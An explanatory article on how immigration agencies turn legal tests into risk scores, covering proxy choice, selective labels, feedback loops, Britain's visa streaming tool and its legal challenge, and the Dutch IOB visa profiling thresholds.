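# Objective misspecification in state immigration risk-scoring systems

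## How an immigration question becomes a risk score

Immigration authorities in several countries use scores, profiles and automated rules to sort visa applicants, couples who plan to marry, and migrants whom the state wants to deport. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study of Canada's system for sorting visitor-visa applications, lists visa triage, risk assessment, fraud detection and eligibility checks among the uses that have spread across jurisdictions. Triage means sorting cases, before anyone decides them, into streams that receive more or less scrutiny. A triage system can leave the decision itself to an official.

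Objective misspecification occurs when the quantity that an agency sets a system to measure or optimise differs from what the system's makers intended or the law required. This is a separate problem from how well the system sorts people by that quantity. Immigration is prone to misspecification because the law often depends on a future event, such as whether a visitor will go home on time, while an agency's database records past events, such as how often officials refused similar people.

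### Three decisions and what the law requires

An official deciding on a visit visa has to predict what the applicant will do. Under Britain's *Immigration Rules Appendix V*, applicants must satisfy the decision maker that they are genuine visitors. A genuine visitor will leave at the end of the visit, will not in effect live in the country through repeated visits, has a permitted purpose, will not do prohibited things such as taking a job, and has enough money.

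The European Union's Visa Code governs short stays in the Schengen area, the group of European countries that issue a common visa. Under its chapter *Examination of and decision on an application*, consulates must consider whether the applicant presents a risk of illegal immigration and whether he or she intends to leave before the visa expires. They must not refuse an application automatically because of an earlier refusal. The European condition is partly about intention, whereas the British one is about conduct, so a traveller who intends to go home but then falls ill could meet the European condition and fail the British one.

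Officials deciding on a Schengen visa do not have to be certain whether the applicant intends to leave, but they must determine whether there is a reasonable doubt about it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2013) described this test in *A ‘Schengen visa’ may be refused only on the grounds expressly provided*, its summary of a ruling on Mr Koushkaki, an Iranian to whom the German embassy in Tehran had denied a visa because it doubted that he would return. Officials must examine the applicant's individual circumstances, including his family, social and economic situation, his earlier stays and his ties at home and in Europe, as well as general conditions in the country where he lives.

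Under Britain's *Immigration and Asylum Act 1999*, a marriage is a sham if three conditions all hold: at least one partner is neither British nor Irish and lacks the residence rights that Britain preserved for some Europeans after Brexit; the couple have no genuine relationship; and one or both are marrying to get round immigration law or to gain a right to live in the country. Deciding whom to investigate is a different question, and the *Immigration Act 2014* requires the government to have reasonable grounds for suspecting a sham before it investigates a proposed marriage. According to a government factsheet quoted by the law firm Kingsley Napley, officials check referred couples against "intelligence-based risk profiles and factors", together with reports from registration officials and other information.

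Under the US federal regulation *Apprehension, custody, and detention* (eCFR), an officer may release many of the migrants arrested for deportation proceedings. The decision depends on two forecasts, because the migrant must show that release would not endanger people or property and that he or she is likely to appear at future proceedings. The Board of Immigration Appeals (2025), which reviews immigration judges' decisions, restated that the detained person ordinarily bears the burden of proof. Which migrants get this individual test is now in dispute. *Supreme Court to hear dispute over Trump's mandatory detention policy* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the court will consider whether the administration can detain tens of thousands of immigrants without access to bond hearings, where a judge can order release against a financial guarantee.

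### From legal test to decision

*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) uses the term "problem formulation" for translating a real-world problem into a prediction task. An immigration agency starts with a legal test, chooses a target to predict, and selects a proxy for that target. It then uses the resulting score to assign each case to a track before an official makes a decision.

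The target is what the decision should depend on. An agency that applies the British visitor rule might choose "will this applicant overstay?", which already leaves out most of the rule. A visitor who works illegally for three weeks and flies home on time would count as a success. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) summarises fieldwork among data scientists in which Passi and Barocas showed that people arrive at a target through judgment and negotiation rather than taking it directly from the data.

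A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the target. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, write Y* for the outcome that people care about and cannot observe, and Y for the recorded outcome that a model predicts in its place. Two of their examples are medical need, for which a model may substitute the cost of care, and recidivism, for which it may substitute re-arrest. Immigration offers plenty of candidates:

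| Decision | Target | A possible proxy | What else the proxy picks up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grant a visit visa | Whether this person will leave on time | Share of similar applicants whom officials refused | Officials' habits, missing paperwork |
| Investigate a couple | Whether the relationship is genuine | Resemblance to couples whom investigators earlier judged to be shams | Which couples investigators chose to look at |
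| Detain or release | Whether this person will appear and harm nobody | Arrest record | Where police make arrests |

(The word has a second use. A feature, meaning any trait that goes into a score, can be a proxy for a protected characteristic, as when a place of birth stands in for ethnicity.)

Consulates can profile applicants by risk without a computer. The European Commission's *Visa Code Handbook I* (2024) tells them to define "profiles" of applicants who present a specific risk, and lists signs of a stable life: family ties, marital status, salary, regular income, and owning a house. Most of these are easy to record in a database. But the handbook also tells consulates to assess each application on its own merits whatever the profile, and warns that the signs can mislead. An unemployed applicant may be financially very secure, and a well-paid one may have personal reasons to stay on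 illegally. The handbook notes that often only an interview brings this out, so a system that uses only the application form can record an applicant's salary but miss the explanation given in the interview.

A subtler problem with the choice of proxy is that risk under past decisions can differ from risk under some other decision, as shown in work by Coston and colleagues (also summarised in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*). Suppose that most of the migrants whom a detention agency released in the past had paid a bond. They had money at stake, so their record of turning up in court may be a poor guide to whether someone released without a bond will turn up.

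The score turns the proxy into a number or a grade for one case. People have to decide which earlier cases count as similar and where to set the cut-offs. "Reasonable doubt" has no set percentage, so whoever draws the line between medium and high risk is interpreting the law, perhaps without noticing.

An application's track depends on its score, but it may depend as much on staffing. An agency with enough officers to examine one file in five closely could label the highest-scoring fifth of applicants "high risk" even if only two in a hundred of them would overstay. The label would then reflect the agency's capacity more than the applicants' likelihood of overstaying.

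In the last step, an official with limited time reviews the file and its label. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output more than the evidence warrants, is a reasonable worry here, but its size is uncertain. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, reports a null result on whether arbitrary variation in algorithmic scores swayed human reviewers. That result may not carry over to visa officers, who see a red flag on a crowded screen, whereas admissions staff weigh a whole application. Small arbitrary differences between scores are also a weaker test of automation bias than a confident wrong label. Officials can also correct a score when they have information it omits, like the physician in Guerdan and colleagues' example who has fresh test results that a model lacks.

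The track influences even an official who has no automation bias, because it affects how long they spend on a file. Someone who spends an hour on a file will tend to find more inconsistencies than someone who spends five minutes, and inconsistencies are grounds for refusal.

### When the objective is wrong

Only some criticisms of immigration risk scores concern the objective. If an agency wants to find likely overstayers, sets its system to predict overstays, keeps sound exit records and still gets many cases wrong, its predictions of the right target are inaccurate. More cases or a better model may help.

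If exit records identify overstayers of one nationality more reliably than those of another, the data are biased. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), by Passi and Barocas, describes how an agency may measure its chosen outcome less accurately for some groups, and how a model that treats arrests as a reliable proxy for crime will replicate the bias in the arrests.

If the agency sets its system to predict refusals, it has misspecified the objective, and adding more refusals to the database will not fix the problem. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) states the general rule: "A poor target variable cannot be ironed out with additional data."

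The line between biased data and a wrong objective is blurry, since a badly skewed record of overstays is itself a proxy that has diverged from what it is meant to measure. One way to classify a case is to ask whether a complete and accurate record of whatever the system predicts would fix the problem. It would for the agency with patchy exit data, but the agency that predicts refusals would still not know who goes home.

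*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) explains that a model may predict the proxy well and still be inaccurate on the true outcome when the gap between them is not random. The gap between refusals and overstays is unlikely to be random, because officials refuse people for reasons, good or bad. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) separates permissible proxies, which are reasonable stand-ins for a target nobody can observe, from impermissible ones, such as race or an unrelated outcome. An agency that checks its score only against a permissible proxy can approve a system that also predicts an impermissible one very well.

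Some critics object to systems that do what the law intends. If a legislature required detention for a certain class of migrants and a score identified that class correctly, the score would have the right objective, and a person who thought the law cruel would be disagreeing with the legislature. The definition is more awkward to apply if a ministry wants a tool that produces as many refusals as possible and gets one. The tool would do what its makers wanted but fail to apply the legal test. It would still be misspecified when measured against the law, which is the standard an applicant can rely on in court.

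### The outcomes nobody sees

An agency that picks the right target still doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have overstayed. For example, if 1,000 people apply for visas and officials refuse 300 of them, 700 can travel. Suppose all 700 do and 35 overstay, which is 5 per cent. The agency's records would be the same whether all or none of the 300 would have overstayed. If all of them would have, every refusal was right and the overstay rate among all 1,000 applicants would have been 33.5 per cent. If none of them would have, officials made 300 mistakes and the rate would have been 3.5 per cent.

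An immigration agency observes outcomes only for people it let in or released, so its data don't show when it refused or detained someone wrongly. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes how past decisions hide the true outcome in some cases. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives parallels from bail and lending. A defendant in jail has no chance to skip trial, and a bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

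The 300 refused applicants would resemble the 700 admitted ones only if officials had, in effect, refused people at random. In that case, at a 5 per cent overstay rate, 15 of the 300 would have overstayed and 285 would have complied. A more careful estimate compares refused applicants with admitted ones who share the same recorded traits, but this requires strict assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets a single answer only by assuming that admission was in effect random among people with the same recorded traits, and that people of every recorded type could have been either admitted or refused. When the decision maker saw information that the algorithm lacks, as in a visa interview, the paper offers only partial results, which narrow the range of possible answers. If officials refuse nearly everyone who fits a certain description,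 there are few admitted people to compare them with.

De-Arteaga and her co-authors argue that standard corrections often fail even when no information is hidden, and they propose drawing on cases where experts decide consistently. That seems risky for visas, because officers who share a mistaken belief about a nationality will also decide consistently.

The gap affects how agencies judge themselves because it hides some kinds of mistakes more than others. A visitor who overstays can be counted in a statistic, but a grandmother who missed a wedding because she was wrongly refused is not. An agency that learns only from recorded mistakes will therefore see reasons to be stricter and few to be more lenient. In marriage investigations, the hidden mistakes are the lenient ones, since officials may never find out about sham marriages among the couples they didn't investigate.

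A feedback loop arises when a system's outputs change the decisions that later become its inputs, so that new data can seem to confirm earlier outputs. If a high refusal rate sends a group to a stricter track, and officers on that track refuse more of the group, the refusal rate stays high. Selective labels remove the evidence that might break the loop. In a stylised example, *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) considers models that accept only people with one value of a trait. The decision maker then observes outcomes only for that group, and all of them are favourable, so the data never contradict the model, whatever the rejected people would have done.

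### Rules, profiles and models

Three broad types of system produce these scores. A hand-written rule sends applicants to close scrutiny if they have traits chosen by an official, such as being single, under 30 and from a named country. A statistical risk profile is a combination of traits, such as nationality, age group and trip purpose. Analysts count how often some past outcome occurred among people with that combination, and if it was common, everyone who shares the combination is marked as higher risk. A machine-learned model is a formula that software fits to thousands of earlier cases, working out how much weight to give each trait.

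A hand-written rule, a profile and a machine-learned model can all have the wrong objective. The rule may be based on an official's memory of who usually gets turned down, the profile may be based on a tally of refusals, and the model may reproduce a file of past decisions. Replacing the rule with the model may improve the predictions without changing the objective, but a reviewer then has to look elsewhere to find that objective. Anyone who obtains a hand-written rule can at least read it and ask its author for the reason. For a profile, the reviewer needs to know which outcome the analysts counted. For a machine-learned model, the reviewer needs to find the training label, which is the recorded outcome that the software fitted its formula to and can't be identified from a list of the model's input features.

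## Britain's visa streaming tool, 2015 to 2020

From 2015 to August 2020 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used software called the streaming tool to rate visa applications red, amber or green before an official decided them. Its visa department, UK Visas and Immigration (UKVI), received more than 3.2 million applications in 2018. The ratings were based partly on data about refusals, though it is still unclear how much refusals affected them. Most of the public evidence comes from a watchdog, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, and from a lawsuit that ended before any judge heard it.

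### What went into a rating

The tool did not use machine learning. Caroline Nokes, then immigration minister, told the House of Commons in June 2019 that it was an "automated flowchart" of yes/no questions which allocated applications and did not decide them (Parallel Parliament, 2019). David Bolt, then chief inspector, described it slightly differently in *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* (2020), as a database that scored various factors and turned the scores into a colour. On either account, officials had chosen the factors by hand and supplied statistics about groups of past applicants.

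The tool's factors included nationality, age, reason for travel and travel history. Local risk profiles added traits such as the applicant's occupation or sponsor. The tool also used a year of what the Home Office called "immigration harm" data, which its enforcement arm collected worldwide and attributed to particular groups of applicants. Some factors counted in an applicant's favour, such as earlier trips to Britain or a record of obeying visa conditions.

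Nationality also entered the tool through a confidential list. Discrimination by nationality is normally unlawful in Britain, but ministers can authorise it for some immigration purposes. A 2015 authorisation let staff scrutinise more closely the nationalities that posed the greatest risk to immigration controls. According to the announcement on Parallel Parliament (2015), the Home Office was to review the list every quarter and send it to ministers for approval.

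In its reply to Bolt's 2020 report, the Home Office confirmed that the tool used this list "in combination" with other criteria. It refused to publish the list, arguing that applicants could use it to manipulate the system and that disclosure would harm relations with other countries. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) instead describes an automatic red rating for anyone with a listed nationality. The two accounts are hard to reconcile without the list and the scoring weights.

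*An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017) records the Home Office's definitions of the colours. Green meant low risk, amber meant mixed or limited evidence with "potential for refusal", and red meant an apparently "greater likelihood of refusal because of the individual's circumstances". Red was thus defined by the official's likely decision, whereas the visitor rules are about what the applicant will do. The wording may have been loose, since an official who applies the rules well will refuse the people who fail them.

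At least one internal review judged the tool by officials' decisions. In September 2018 UKVI looked at Indian applications and found that officials had granted 65 per cent of those the tool had rated red and 88 per cent of those rated amber. It concluded that the streaming criteria "could be tighter". But UKVI could not tell from grant rates alone whether so many red applications succeeded because the tool flagged too many people who would have gone home on time, or because officials were too lenient with people who would not.

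### What a colour changed

The rating affected how long an official could spend on an application, because managers set daily benchmarks for each colour. The figures below are the benchmarks for the Croydon office in south London and its decisions on visit visas in January and February 2017. The minutes assume a seven-hour working day.

| Rating | Applications | Share refused | Benchmark per official per day | Minutes per decision |
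| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green | 13,560 | 3.64% | 75 | 5.6 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 18.92% | 35 | 12 |
| Red | 6,421 | 51.41% | 25 | 16.8 |

Actual workloads could be heavier. The Istanbul visa office reported an average of 137 visit visa decisions per official per day in late 2016, which Bolt calculated as just over three minutes per decision.

The seniority of the decision maker also depended on the application's colour. At the Sheffield office, junior administrative officers decided green and amber applications from students and other applicants under the points-based system, while executive officers, one grade higher, decided the red ones. New decision makers at Croydon started with green applications and gradually moved on to the other colours.

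The rating also determined when officials needed a manager's approval. They needed it to grant a red application, or to refuse a green one when no extra checks or adverse information had come up. The requirement did not apply when they followed the rating, so an official short of time had a reason to agree with the tool. The internal guidance also said that green cases "should normally fall to be issued", meaning granted.

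Officials could see the rating while they decided, and some copied it into their reasons. In 13 of the Croydon files that Bolt's team sampled for the 2017 inspection, officials explained granting the visa with nearly the same generic paragraph, which included the words "Streamed Green. Risk assessment – Low." In an amber case, the official's note recorded extra checks that UKVI later admitted nobody had carried out. Officials also had guidance not to keep copies of supporting documents when they granted a green application, which made the decision difficult to check afterwards.

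### Did the colours sway decisions?

Officials at Croydon refused visit applications rated red about 14 times as often as those rated green. This gap could have arisen because the ratings biased officials, or because the tool was good at identifying weak applications and officials ignored the ratings. Telling these explanations apart would require giving officials the same applications with different ratings, or with none.

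However, red applications did better than amber ones in Croydon's figures for settlement, the route for people who want to live in Britain permanently. In the same two months, officials granted 72.22 per cent of red settlement applications and 62.5 per cent of amber ones.

In 2017 Bolt was concerned about confirmation bias, which he described as an unconscious reluctance to look for evidence that contradicts the rating, or to give it proper weight. He warned that the tool might become "a de facto decision-making tool". He worried most about green-rated applications, because officials decided them quickly and managers mainly checked decisions that went against the rating. Croydon had more than 3,600 of these overrides in the two months, and only five managers to review them. Managers told his inspectors that the rating was only an indicator of risk, but when inspectors later disputed particular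 decisions, managers appeared to cite the rating in defence.

The Home Office rejected Bolt's recommendation on confirmation bias. It replied that officials had to assess every application against the immigration rules regardless of its colour, and that its checks already covered all the streams. In the 2019 debate, Nokes said that Bolt's report had raised no concerns that officials would refuse applications because of streaming, and that its figures showed that officials granted over 51 per cent of applications marked for further scrutiny. The only 51 per cent figure in Bolt's table of visit applications is the share of red applications that officials refused.

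By 2020 Bolt was less worried about applications rated red. He had watched an official grant two linked red applications after looking at the evidence, and staff told him that they were granting 55 per cent of red applications from African visitors. They were granting 99.5 per cent of the green ones, and he doubted that officials were assessing every green application on its merits. Some staff also worried that colleagues relied too much on the tool and were losing the skill of judging risk themselves.

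(UK Human Rights Blog compares a 99.5 per cent success rate for greens with 48.59 per cent for reds. The second number matches Croydon's in early 2017 and the first matches what staff told Bolt in 2019, so the comparison seems to mix two periods.)

After the tool was withdrawn, a manager told Bolt's successor that under it "red was refuse and green was issue". This can't be literally true, since about half of the red visit applications at Croydon succeeded. But it suggests that some people in the department understood the colours as recommendations, which the Home Office had denied.

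### The claimed feedback loop

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, and Foxglove, a non-profit that brings legal challenges over technology, argued that the tool helped to create the evidence for its own ratings. According to UK Human Rights Blog, the ministerial authorisation meant a nationality could go on the list because of a high number of "adverse events", which included overstaying, unauthorised work and refused visa applications. In the two groups' account, applicants with a listed nationality then got red ratings, officials refused more of them, and the new refusals counted as further adverse events when the Home Office next reviewed the list.

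This could happen without any prejudice or confirmation bias. Suppose two nationalities each send 1,000 applications, and 100 in each group contain a fault that justifies refusal. A quick check finds 30 of these faults and a slow check finds 90. If only the first nationality is on the list and so gets the slow check, officials refuse 9 per cent of its applicants and 3 per cent of the other's. At the next review the first nationality looks three times as risky, although both groups had the same number of faulty applications.

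The evidence for the loop is uneven. Some of it comes from official documents and statistics, while the causal claims rest on the claimants' argument:

| Link in the loop | What is documented | What was alleged but never tested in court |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals and enforcement data put a nationality on the list | Refusals counted as adverse events (UK Human Rights Blog) | That refusals, rather than overstays or illegal work, were what kept a nationality listed |
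| The list produces red ratings | The tool used the list (Home Office) | That a listed nationality was enough for a red rating |
| Red ratings bring more refusals | Officials refused reds much more often (Bolt) | That the rating itself caused some of those refusals |
| New refusals keep the nationality on the list | Ministers planned quarterly reviews of the list (Parallel Parliament) | That the tool's own effects kept any nationality on it |

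Stricter screening probably also helped a nationality at the next review, because the people admitted should overstay less often, and a lower overstay rate would count in that nationality's favour. Whether refusals outweighed this depends on how the Home Office weighted different adverse events, which it did not disclose. The public evidence therefore does not establish that the tool locked certain nationalities onto the list. But counting refusals as a reason for closer scrutiny misspecified the objective even if the loop's effect was small.

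### The lawsuit and the suspension

JCWI and Foxglove began their challenge in October 2019, a few months after the *Financial Times* revealed the use of algorithms in visa processing. They exchanged letters with the Home Office, then applied for judicial review in 2020 (Foxglove, *papers filed for judicial review of the Home Office’s visa algorithm*). They wanted the court to declare the tool unlawful and order the Home Office to stop using it.

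Their main argument was direct discrimination under sections 13 and 29 of the Equality Act 2010, according to *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), a note from Monckton Chambers, the barristers' chambers that represented JCWI. Section 13 prohibits treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race, which the Act defines to include nationality. Section 29 applies the prohibition to services and public functions.

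The Home Office could cite the ministerial authorisation, but this permitted only a "more rigorous examination" of applications from listed nationalities. The claimants argued that the ratings had influenced decisions. The dispute over confirmation bias was therefore central to the legal case. The authorisation might have covered the ratings if they only distributed work among officials, but the Home Office had arguably exceeded it if a red rating made refusal more likely for an otherwise identical application.

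JCWI also argued that the loop made the tool irrational. In English law, a court can strike down a government decision as irrational if no reasonable authority could have reached it. The claimants said the tool could class an application as high risk merely because it had classed similar ones that way before. This argument concerns the system's objective, and it would apply even if Parliament had allowed unlimited discrimination by nationality. Foxglove added that the Home Office had failed to carry out the data protection impact assessment that the law required.

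On 3 August 2020 government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool "pending a redesign of the process", and it did so on 7 August. The Home Office would consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality in the redesign, and it promised to carry out and disclose equality and data protection assessments for any new system. In their letter, the lawyers denied that the tool was discriminatory. The department told the *Guardian* that it did not accept JCWI's allegations, in a statement quoted in EIN's *Home Office suspends use of digital streaming tool for visa applications*.

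The two sides described the outcome very differently. On the claimants' side, JCWI's legal policy director, Chai Patel, said that the decision "effectively concedes the claim", and Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* called it the first successful judicial review of a British government algorithm. The claimants got the halt they had asked for, but not a declaration that the tool was unlawful. No judge ruled on discrimination or the feedback loop, so the case set no precedent. The timing may have made it easier for the Home Office to give way. Senior managers later acknowledged that the pandemic, when few people were applying for visit visas, had been a convenient time to replace the tool.

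### What replaced it

The Home Office's interim system for visit visas did not use nationality. Staff checked each application by hand for four attributes:

- travel to Britain or Ireland, or residence in the Schengen area or the wider European Economic Area, in the previous five years
- a trip costing no more than 10 per cent of the applicant's annual income
- two years of employment or self-employment, by the applicant or a sponsor
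- a planned stay of under a month

An application with at least three of the four attributes was "non-complex" and went to an administrative officer. The rest were "complex" and went to an executive officer. These details come from *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023), by David Neal, who followed Bolt as chief inspector. The attributes describe individuals, but they are related to where people live. A first-time traveller on a modest salary in a poor country would lack the first attribute and probably the second, and lacking two made an application complex.

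The Home Office had promised a redesign by 30 October 2020. According to Neal, the nationality list returned with revised routing guidance on 30 October 2021, although the department had already refreshed a list in April 2021 under a new ministerial authorisation. In November 2021 the department introduced the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS), which automated part of the process. CARS was still in use and officially "interim" when Neal's inspectors visited in January 2023.

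Under the new, narrower criteria, a nationality could be listed based on the number of its nationals who had claimed asylum in Britain, or the rate at which officials had refused its applicants under two paragraphs of the immigration rules on false statements and deception. Ordinary refusals for lack of funds no longer counted. This should weaken the feedback loop but does not remove it. At Croydon, staff found 80 to 100 forgeries in one week through applications that CARS had sent for extra checks, notably more than before. Those checks are useful, but if officials apply them mainly to listed nationalities, they will also record more deception among those nationalities.

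CARS also used risk profiles. The Home Office gave Neal 42, of which 41 sent applications to the complex stream, covering 21 nationalities. Apart from a rule that favoured four low-risk nationalities, he found none that relied on nationality alone. Some were still broad. One covered everyone of a certain nationality who applied for a six-month visit visa at a particular application centre. The justification was that about 6 per cent of matching applicants had claimed asylum after getting a visa. That figure at least measured something people did after arrival, but it also meant that about 94 per cent of matching applicants had not claimed asylum.

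Neal concluded that the system appeared to comply with equality law, and that its designers had dealt with the ethical problems of the streaming tool. In 81 of 100 sampled applications, his inspectors saw no sign that routing had influenced the decision. In the other 19, officials had written that they had taken the routing into account, but staff said this was standard wording. Several decision makers said they did not look at the result. One reported having "no faith" in it because of errors in the data colleagues entered.

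His more serious criticisms concerned upkeep and local practice. Thirteen profiles were past their review dates and another 13 had no review date recorded. Five of the ten equality assessments sampled cited Wikipedia for statistics. One office required staff to refer first-time travellers from Africa to a senior caseworker, although the policy contained no such rule and inspectors were not satisfied that the requirement had a legal basis. Applicants whose cases were routed as complex also tended to wait longer, even if routing did not affect the result. Of the applications that arrived on 1 November 2022, officials decided about 92 per cent of the non-complex ones within 15 working days, but only half of the complex ones.

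Managers told Neal that in the long term they wanted to use the immigration rules to allow closer scrutiny of some nationalities. In 2026 the Home Office used a rule change to single out four nationalities for a "visa brake" on students, though its purpose was different. The claimants in the High Court case *R (Sadat & ors; Farah & ors) v Home Secretary* (2026) challenged how the Home Office had chosen the nationalities, particularly Sudan. The court dismissed the challenge, Salmon reports in *The visa brake judgement sheds light on Home Office decision-making*. Unlike the streaming tool's list, the brake's list was public, so the claimants knew what they were challenging.

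## How the Dutch visa profiles are built

The Dutch foreign ministry sorts applications for short-stay Schengen visas with a system called Informatie Ondersteund Beslissen (IOB, "information-supported decision-making"), which it began developing in 2015. Like Britain's streaming tool, IOB advises officials on how closely to examine an application, but the officials make the decision. *Information Supported Decision*, the system's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, gives 2017 as the starting date and listed IOB as still in use in March 2025.

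Hanke Bruins Slot, then foreign minister, said in 2024 that the ministry had deliberately departed from the British method, because its profiles never use nationality on its own. She was answering questions from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, published as *Vragen van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66) aan de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2024). The Home Office said something similar about its own tool, so the contrast may be smaller than she suggested. But the Dutch system is easier to examine, because its thresholds are public in *Report on Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2024), an audit by the Canadian company SigmaRed. The minister sent the audit to parliament with some passages blacked out.

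### From application to track

The ministry's visa software passes each new application to a database called the BAO, the Dutch initials for "Foreign Affairs analysis environment". According to *Informatie Ondersteund Beslissen* (2023), a note by the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, the BAO then searches for records about the applicant, the sponsor or the employer in earlier visa applications and in data from the border police, the immigration service, the agency that returns migrants and the labour inspectorate. It also checks whether the application fits one of the ministry's profiles, which can be favourable or risky.

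A match with a record from one of the partner agencies is a hit. (The register also uses the word for a match with a profile, but here it refers only to agency records.)

The BAO turns the matches into a score, in which information about the individual always outweighs a profile. The score determines whether the system recommends the fast, regular or intensive track. Most applications go to the fast track and a small share to the intensive one. The regular track is for people about whom the BAO has no records and who fit no profile. SigmaRed found that the median application took 6 days on the fast track, 7 on the regular track and 13 on the intensive track.

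A Ministry of Foreign Affairs factsheet for visa applicants (2023) illustrates the process with a fictional traveller called Fred. He overstayed an earlier visa, which produces a hit. He also fits a favourable profile, because many people with the same trip purpose, nationality and age group have travelled without problems. The official interviews Fred about the overstay, believes his explanation and grants the visa.

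In this example the official sees both the hit and the profile. According to the ministry's note, however, officials get a brief description of a hit but cannot look into the profiles or the agencies' records. An official who knows that a file is on the intensive track because of an old overstay can ask about it, rather than guess at the problem from the word "intensive" alone.

### Seven traits and 200 applications

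A profile can use seven traits: the main purpose of the trip, the place of application, nationality, gender, age group, civil status and occupation. The ministry groups applications by these traits in that fixed order, according to *Informatie Ondersteund Beslissen* (Terstegge and Hutter, 2022). The ministry commissioned this second opinion from a privacy consultancy after its own data protection officer had told it to stop profiling applicants.

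Each profile must combine at least three traits, including both personal details and details of the application. According to the ministry's note, for example, officials may build a profile from trip purpose, nationality and gender, but not from age, gender and nationality.

Lighthouse Reports' *Ethnic Profiling*, an investigation with the newspaper *NRC*, describes two leaked risk profiles. One covers Surinamese men aged 26 to 40 who applied in Paramaribo, the capital of Suriname, and the other covers unmarried Nepalese men aged around 35 to 40 who wanted tourist visas. The Surinamese profile follows the rule on combining traits, since the place of application is not a personal detail. But Surinamese men living in Suriname would be expected to apply in Paramaribo, so this fourth trait probably excludes few people. That leaves the profile close to the combination of age, gender and nationality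 that the ministry says it does not allow.

Wopke Hoekstra, foreign minister when the investigation appeared, denied in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz en Podt (beiden D66)* (2023) that everyone who applied in Paramaribo got a high risk score. He also said that the ministry generates about 1,100 profiles every month from current data, and that the great majority are favourable.

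The data cover adults who applied for short-stay visas in the previous five years, and a profile needs at least 200 applications. (Terstegge and Hutter describe a much stricter minimum of 200 cases of the risky behaviour itself, but the factsheet and SigmaRed both refer to applications.) The 200-application minimum excludes most narrow groups. SigmaRed's data contained 20 trip purposes, 89 places of application, 138 nationalities, 2 genders, 5 age groups, 9 civil statuses and 36 occupations, which makes almost 800 million possible combinations of all seven traits, but the full dataset had only about 2.5 million applications. The ministry therefore has to use fairly broad groups, and a group's record is less informative about any one member as the group gets broader.

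Even 200 applications is a small sample for rare events. A group whose true hit rate is 0.5 per cent would have one hit in 200 applications on average, but about one such group in twelve would have three or more by chance.

### The thresholds

The ministry calculates two percentages for each group: how many applications officials refused, and how many produced a hit. It then applies four rules.

| Type of profile | Hits | Refusals |
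| --- | --- | --- |
| Favourable | Under 0.25% | Under 5% |
| Favourable | 0.25% to 0.5% | Under 2.5% |
| Risk | 1% to 5% | Above 16% |
| Risk | Above 5% | Any |

Groups that meet none of these rules get no profile. As a safeguard, officials' refusals alone cannot give a group a risk profile, so a group with no hits does not get one even if officials refuse half of its applications. However, a group of the minimum size needs only three hits and 33 refusals to get a risk profile, and its other 197 applications may have produced no hits.

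Refusal rates affect both favourable and risk profiles. A group with no hits loses its favourable profile if officials refuse 5 per cent of its applications, and a group with a 3 per cent hit rate gets a risk profile if officials refuse 17 per cent. These refusals are the ministry's own past decisions, so they are an imperfect proxy for what applicants would do.

The ministry says a track is only an estimate of how much work a file needs, but past refusals are a questionable proxy for that too. An application with no proof of funds can be easy to refuse, while one from an honest applicant with an irregular income may take hours to assess.

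### How a profile can confirm itself

The ministry stresses that the algorithm does not learn by itself. Officials wrote its if-then rules, and the thresholds do not change with the data. But the percentages that the ministry compares with those thresholds change every month, as new decisions enter the five-year window and old ones leave it. SigmaRed warned that this could create a feedback loop if the track influenced officials.

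Suppose, for example, that a group has a hit rate of 1.2 per cent and that officials normally refuse 14 per cent of its applications. The group has no profile, because its refusal rate is below the 16 per cent threshold. Then, for one year, officials refuse 29 per cent, perhaps because a travel agent has been submitting incomplete paperwork. If the number of applications is steady, the average refusal rate over that year and four normal years is 17 per cent, and the group gets a risk profile.

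The travel agent then closes, and the applications are as good as before. What happens next depends on how many extra refusals the intensive track causes:

| | Track adds 4 points | Track adds 1 point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals in each new month | 18% | 15% |
| Five-year rate, four years after the bad year | 20.2% | 17.8% |
| Level where the five-year rate would settle | 18% | 15% |
| Risk profile | Persists | Lapses |

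If the intensive track raises a group's refusal rate by 4 percentage points, the group keeps its profile even after the bad year drops out of the data, because the track keeps refusals above 16 per cent. The group would lose the profile only if its underlying refusal rate fell to 12 per cent, although it had no profile when that rate was 14 per cent.

If the effect is 1 point, the rate falls towards 15 per cent, and the profile lapses when the rate drops below 16. The extra refusals then stop, so the rate gradually falls back towards 14 per cent. Even so, the profile lasts about four years and eight months longer than the problem, because the bad year stays in the window for so long.

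The tipping point in this example is 2 percentage points, the difference between the group's normal refusal rate and the threshold. More generally, the loop can trap groups whose normal refusal rate is just below 16 per cent. If the track adds 4 points, it can trap groups between 12 and 16 per cent; if it adds 1 point, only those between 15 and 16. Groups already above 16 per cent would have a risk profile anyway, as long as their hit rate is high enough.

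Extra refusals could also weaken the loop by lowering the hit rate. If all the hits came from people who were let in, raising refusals from 14 to 18 per cent would reduce the hit rate from 1.2 to about 1.14 per cent. This group would still have a risk profile, because the threshold is 1 per cent.

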